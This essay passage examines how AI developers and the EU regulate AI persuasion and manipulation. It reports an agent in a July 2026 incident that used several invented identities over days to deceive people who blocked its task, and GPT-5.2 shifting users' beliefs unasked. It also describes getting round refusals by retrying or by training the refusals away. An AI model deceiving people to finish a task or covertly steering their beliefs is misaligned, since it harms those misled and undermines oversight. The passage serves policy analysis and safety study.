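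OpenAI said it would now track an ability only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". It did not specify in the announcement which of these criteria persuasion fails. The last is the most likely, because changing a population's beliefs takes time and people can respond in the meantime. The success of corrections in the conspiracy experiments supports this reasoning. It applies much less well to fraud and agents, since someone talked into running harmful code or sending money may be unable to undo it.

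Three measures took the framework's place:

- OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave
- Restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying
- Investigations into misuse, including influence operations

The main loss is a check before release. OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before deploying a model that reaches the "High" level for a tracked ability, and an internal safety group reviews them. Persuasion no longer has such a level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a research subject under the framework. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who was less critical and thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

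Months after the change, GPT-5.2 resisted promoting conspiracy theories better than any of its rivals in the experiment, which is a good reason not to assume that OpenAI lost interest in the problem. But the result doesn't commit OpenAI to making its next model behave the same way, so users have to trust the company to keep this up.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers its safety framework covers (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the latest version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably lead to severe additional harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

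The process has three stages:

1. Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before releasing it. It sets an "alert threshold" below the real one, as a safety margin.
2. If the model crosses the alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the real one.
3. If it reaches the real threshold, the company must add safeguards and make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to agree before the model goes to the public.

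When the company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can take into account that rival models are just as capable and less well protected. This could weaken the limit considerably. The reasoning makes sense, because a propagandist could use the rival model instead. But if every developer reasoned this way, they would all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people in the UK. 421 of them talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while the other 189 read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people donated money or signed a petition.

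Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was told to persuade. Both models influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the alert threshold.

Kowal and colleagues object that the test was too small to be very reassuring. On one measure, how often people switched sides, Gemini 3 Pro's estimated effect was more than twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error covered almost the whole chart. They think the new model was probably more persuasive as well as more willing. That is a reasonable guess, but margins that wide give it little support. Their objection is stronger on another point, which is that a test this imprecise could miss the kind of increase between generations that it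 is meant to detect.

In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), the largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro:

**odds ratio = odds of a change after talking with the model ÷ odds of a change after reading the flashcards**

The practical effect of an odds ratio of 3.6 depends on how many people the flashcards persuaded. If they persuaded 10 in 100 people, the model persuaded about 29 in 100. If they persuaded only 1 in 100, the model persuaded between 3 and 4. Neither document gives the value of the alert threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the models were.

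The company tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which makes it reason for longer. The lack of any increase is weak evidence that longer reasoning does not make a model more persuasive to people, since the two models differ in other ways and the card reports only the largest of several effects.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic has mostly dealt with persuasion by publishing research, including the 2024 comparison of five Claude models, the market in which Claude agents bargained on behalf of volunteers, and the trial with 50 analysts. When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Mowshowitz noted that the similar frameworks at other labs, which included Anthropic, didn't cover it either.

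The trial is more informative about agents than anything in the Gemini documents, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a result that reflects badly on its product. But each study used a different task, so they can't show whether Claude is becoming more persuasive, and none includes a level of influence that would delay a release. The two results for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also suggest that Anthropic has trained its models much more thoroughly to refuse to promote violence than to refuse to promote falsehoods.

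xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous abilities that the company assesses, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. An assessment is not a safeguard, though. xAI's earlier Grok 4 promoted conspiracy theories in 94% of conversations, mostly with false claims.

### The EU's rules

Companies write these policies themselves and can change them, as OpenAI did, but the European Union's AI Act is binding. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would probably cover an assistant that secretly steered customers into ruinous purchases, though probably not a chatbot that made a one-sided but accurate case for a bypass.

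The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories have to:

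- Write a safety framework and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept
- Test each model and reduce its risks to that level before release
- Report their assessment to the EU's AI Office, and tell it about serious incidents

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the code. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation, just months after it had removed persuasion from its own framework. At least one developer has also adopted the code's four categories of systemic risk in its own framework, according to a copy published by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

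The code's main weakness is that developers choose their own limit. For biological weapons, they can at least check whether a model would help someone complete a known step. For persuasion, nobody has established how large a shift on an opinion scale would be dangerous, so a developer could set the limit almost anywhere. The code also describes manipulation as a danger to large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it may not cover an agent that deceives a single volunteer to get its software code accepted.

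### What the safeguards miss

A model's refusals don't stop someone from misleading people with another model that complies. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. In a small student project in January 2026, Begmuratov gave four open-weight models 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and the models argued for them 85% to 100% of the time. Even if developers trained such models to refuse, users could train that behaviour away, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o. Users could also make the models more persuasive. In the 19-model study, choosing the best of twelve replies made a small Llama model as persuasive as an early version of GPT-4o.

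A refusal rate also has to be very high to stop someone who can try again. GPT-5.2 promoted the theory in 21% of conversations. If each attempt were independent, someone who started five conversations would have about a 70% chance that the model complied in at least one, and software could discard the refusals before the target saw them. The attempts probably aren't independent, because GPT-5.2 may always refuse for some theories and always comply for others. But the same reasoning applies to any safeguard that works only most of the time.

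Accuracy rules have a different gap because true statements can mislead. In the experiment with standard GPT-4o, the most accurate quarter of the promotion conversations still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the overall average. A model can do this by listing suspicious details and leaving out the innocent explanation, just as the bypass chatbot left out the flood plain. Fact-checking each sentence would not catch this. A better check would compare the listener's beliefs afterwards with what the full evidence supports, but that is far harder to automate.

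The tests are also a poor fit for agents. FAR.AI tells the model to persuade someone, and so does Google DeepMind in its main experiment for judging whether a model is near the threshold. Google DeepMind also counts the manipulative techniques a model uses when asked only to help a simulated user reach a decision. But all of these tests cover one conversation at a time, and none includes a person who is an obstacle to a task the model is trying to finish. In the July 2026 incident, nobody had told the agent to persuade anyone, and it used several identities over several days. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold applies only to misuse, meaning harm that a person causes with the model. An agent that deceives people on its own initiative falls under separate rules on misalignment, which concern models that could undermine human control. An agent that misled a customer's accounts clerk to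 get an invoice paid might not trigger either set of rules.

Developers could test for this by giving an agent an ordinary task, having a simulated colleague withhold the approval it needs, and counting how often the agent lies, invents people or keeps pressing after being refused. They would then have to check that the agent behaves the same way when it believes the colleague is real.

Developers also seem to have made more progress in measuring manipulation than in protecting against it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses manipulation over about eleven pages. Its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons, but none on manipulation.

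### What strict limits would cost

The same skill makes a model good at both spreading and debunking conspiracy theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 reduced belief in them by 17 to 25 points when told to debunk. Models have also raised money for charity and got people to sign petitions they already supported. A limit on how persuasive a model can be would weaken all of these uses, including some of the best tools for answering propaganda, and would do little to stop a propagandist with an open-weight model.

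Limits based on accuracy have much smaller drawbacks, as the third conspiracy experiment showed, but they help only when the facts settle the question. No fact-check can decide whether the minimum wage should be $15. On such subjects, a developer can let its model argue for either side or for neither. OpenAI chose neither when the released version of o1 refused to write political persuasion. Refusing both sides is safer for the developer, but it also denies cheap help to small campaigns that can't afford a consultant.

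A model can also be wrong about what is true. The automated fact-check rated 2% of the participants' theories true and about 7% between true and false, and one common topic was whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A model that argued against everything resembling a conspiracy theory would sometimes talk people out of a correct belief.

This makes GPT-5.2's usual response hard to judge. An open refusal would have left people's beliefs roughly where they were, but GPT-5.2 moved them by 14 points in a direction that neither the participants nor the researchers had asked for. That was almost certainly a good outcome, because nearly all the theories were false. On a contested political question, the same behavior would come close to Altman's worry about a model that talks to the whole world and subtly changes people's minds. If the model refused openly and offered to go through the evidence,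 people could decide whether to be persuaded, and they would learn that someone had tried to mislead them.
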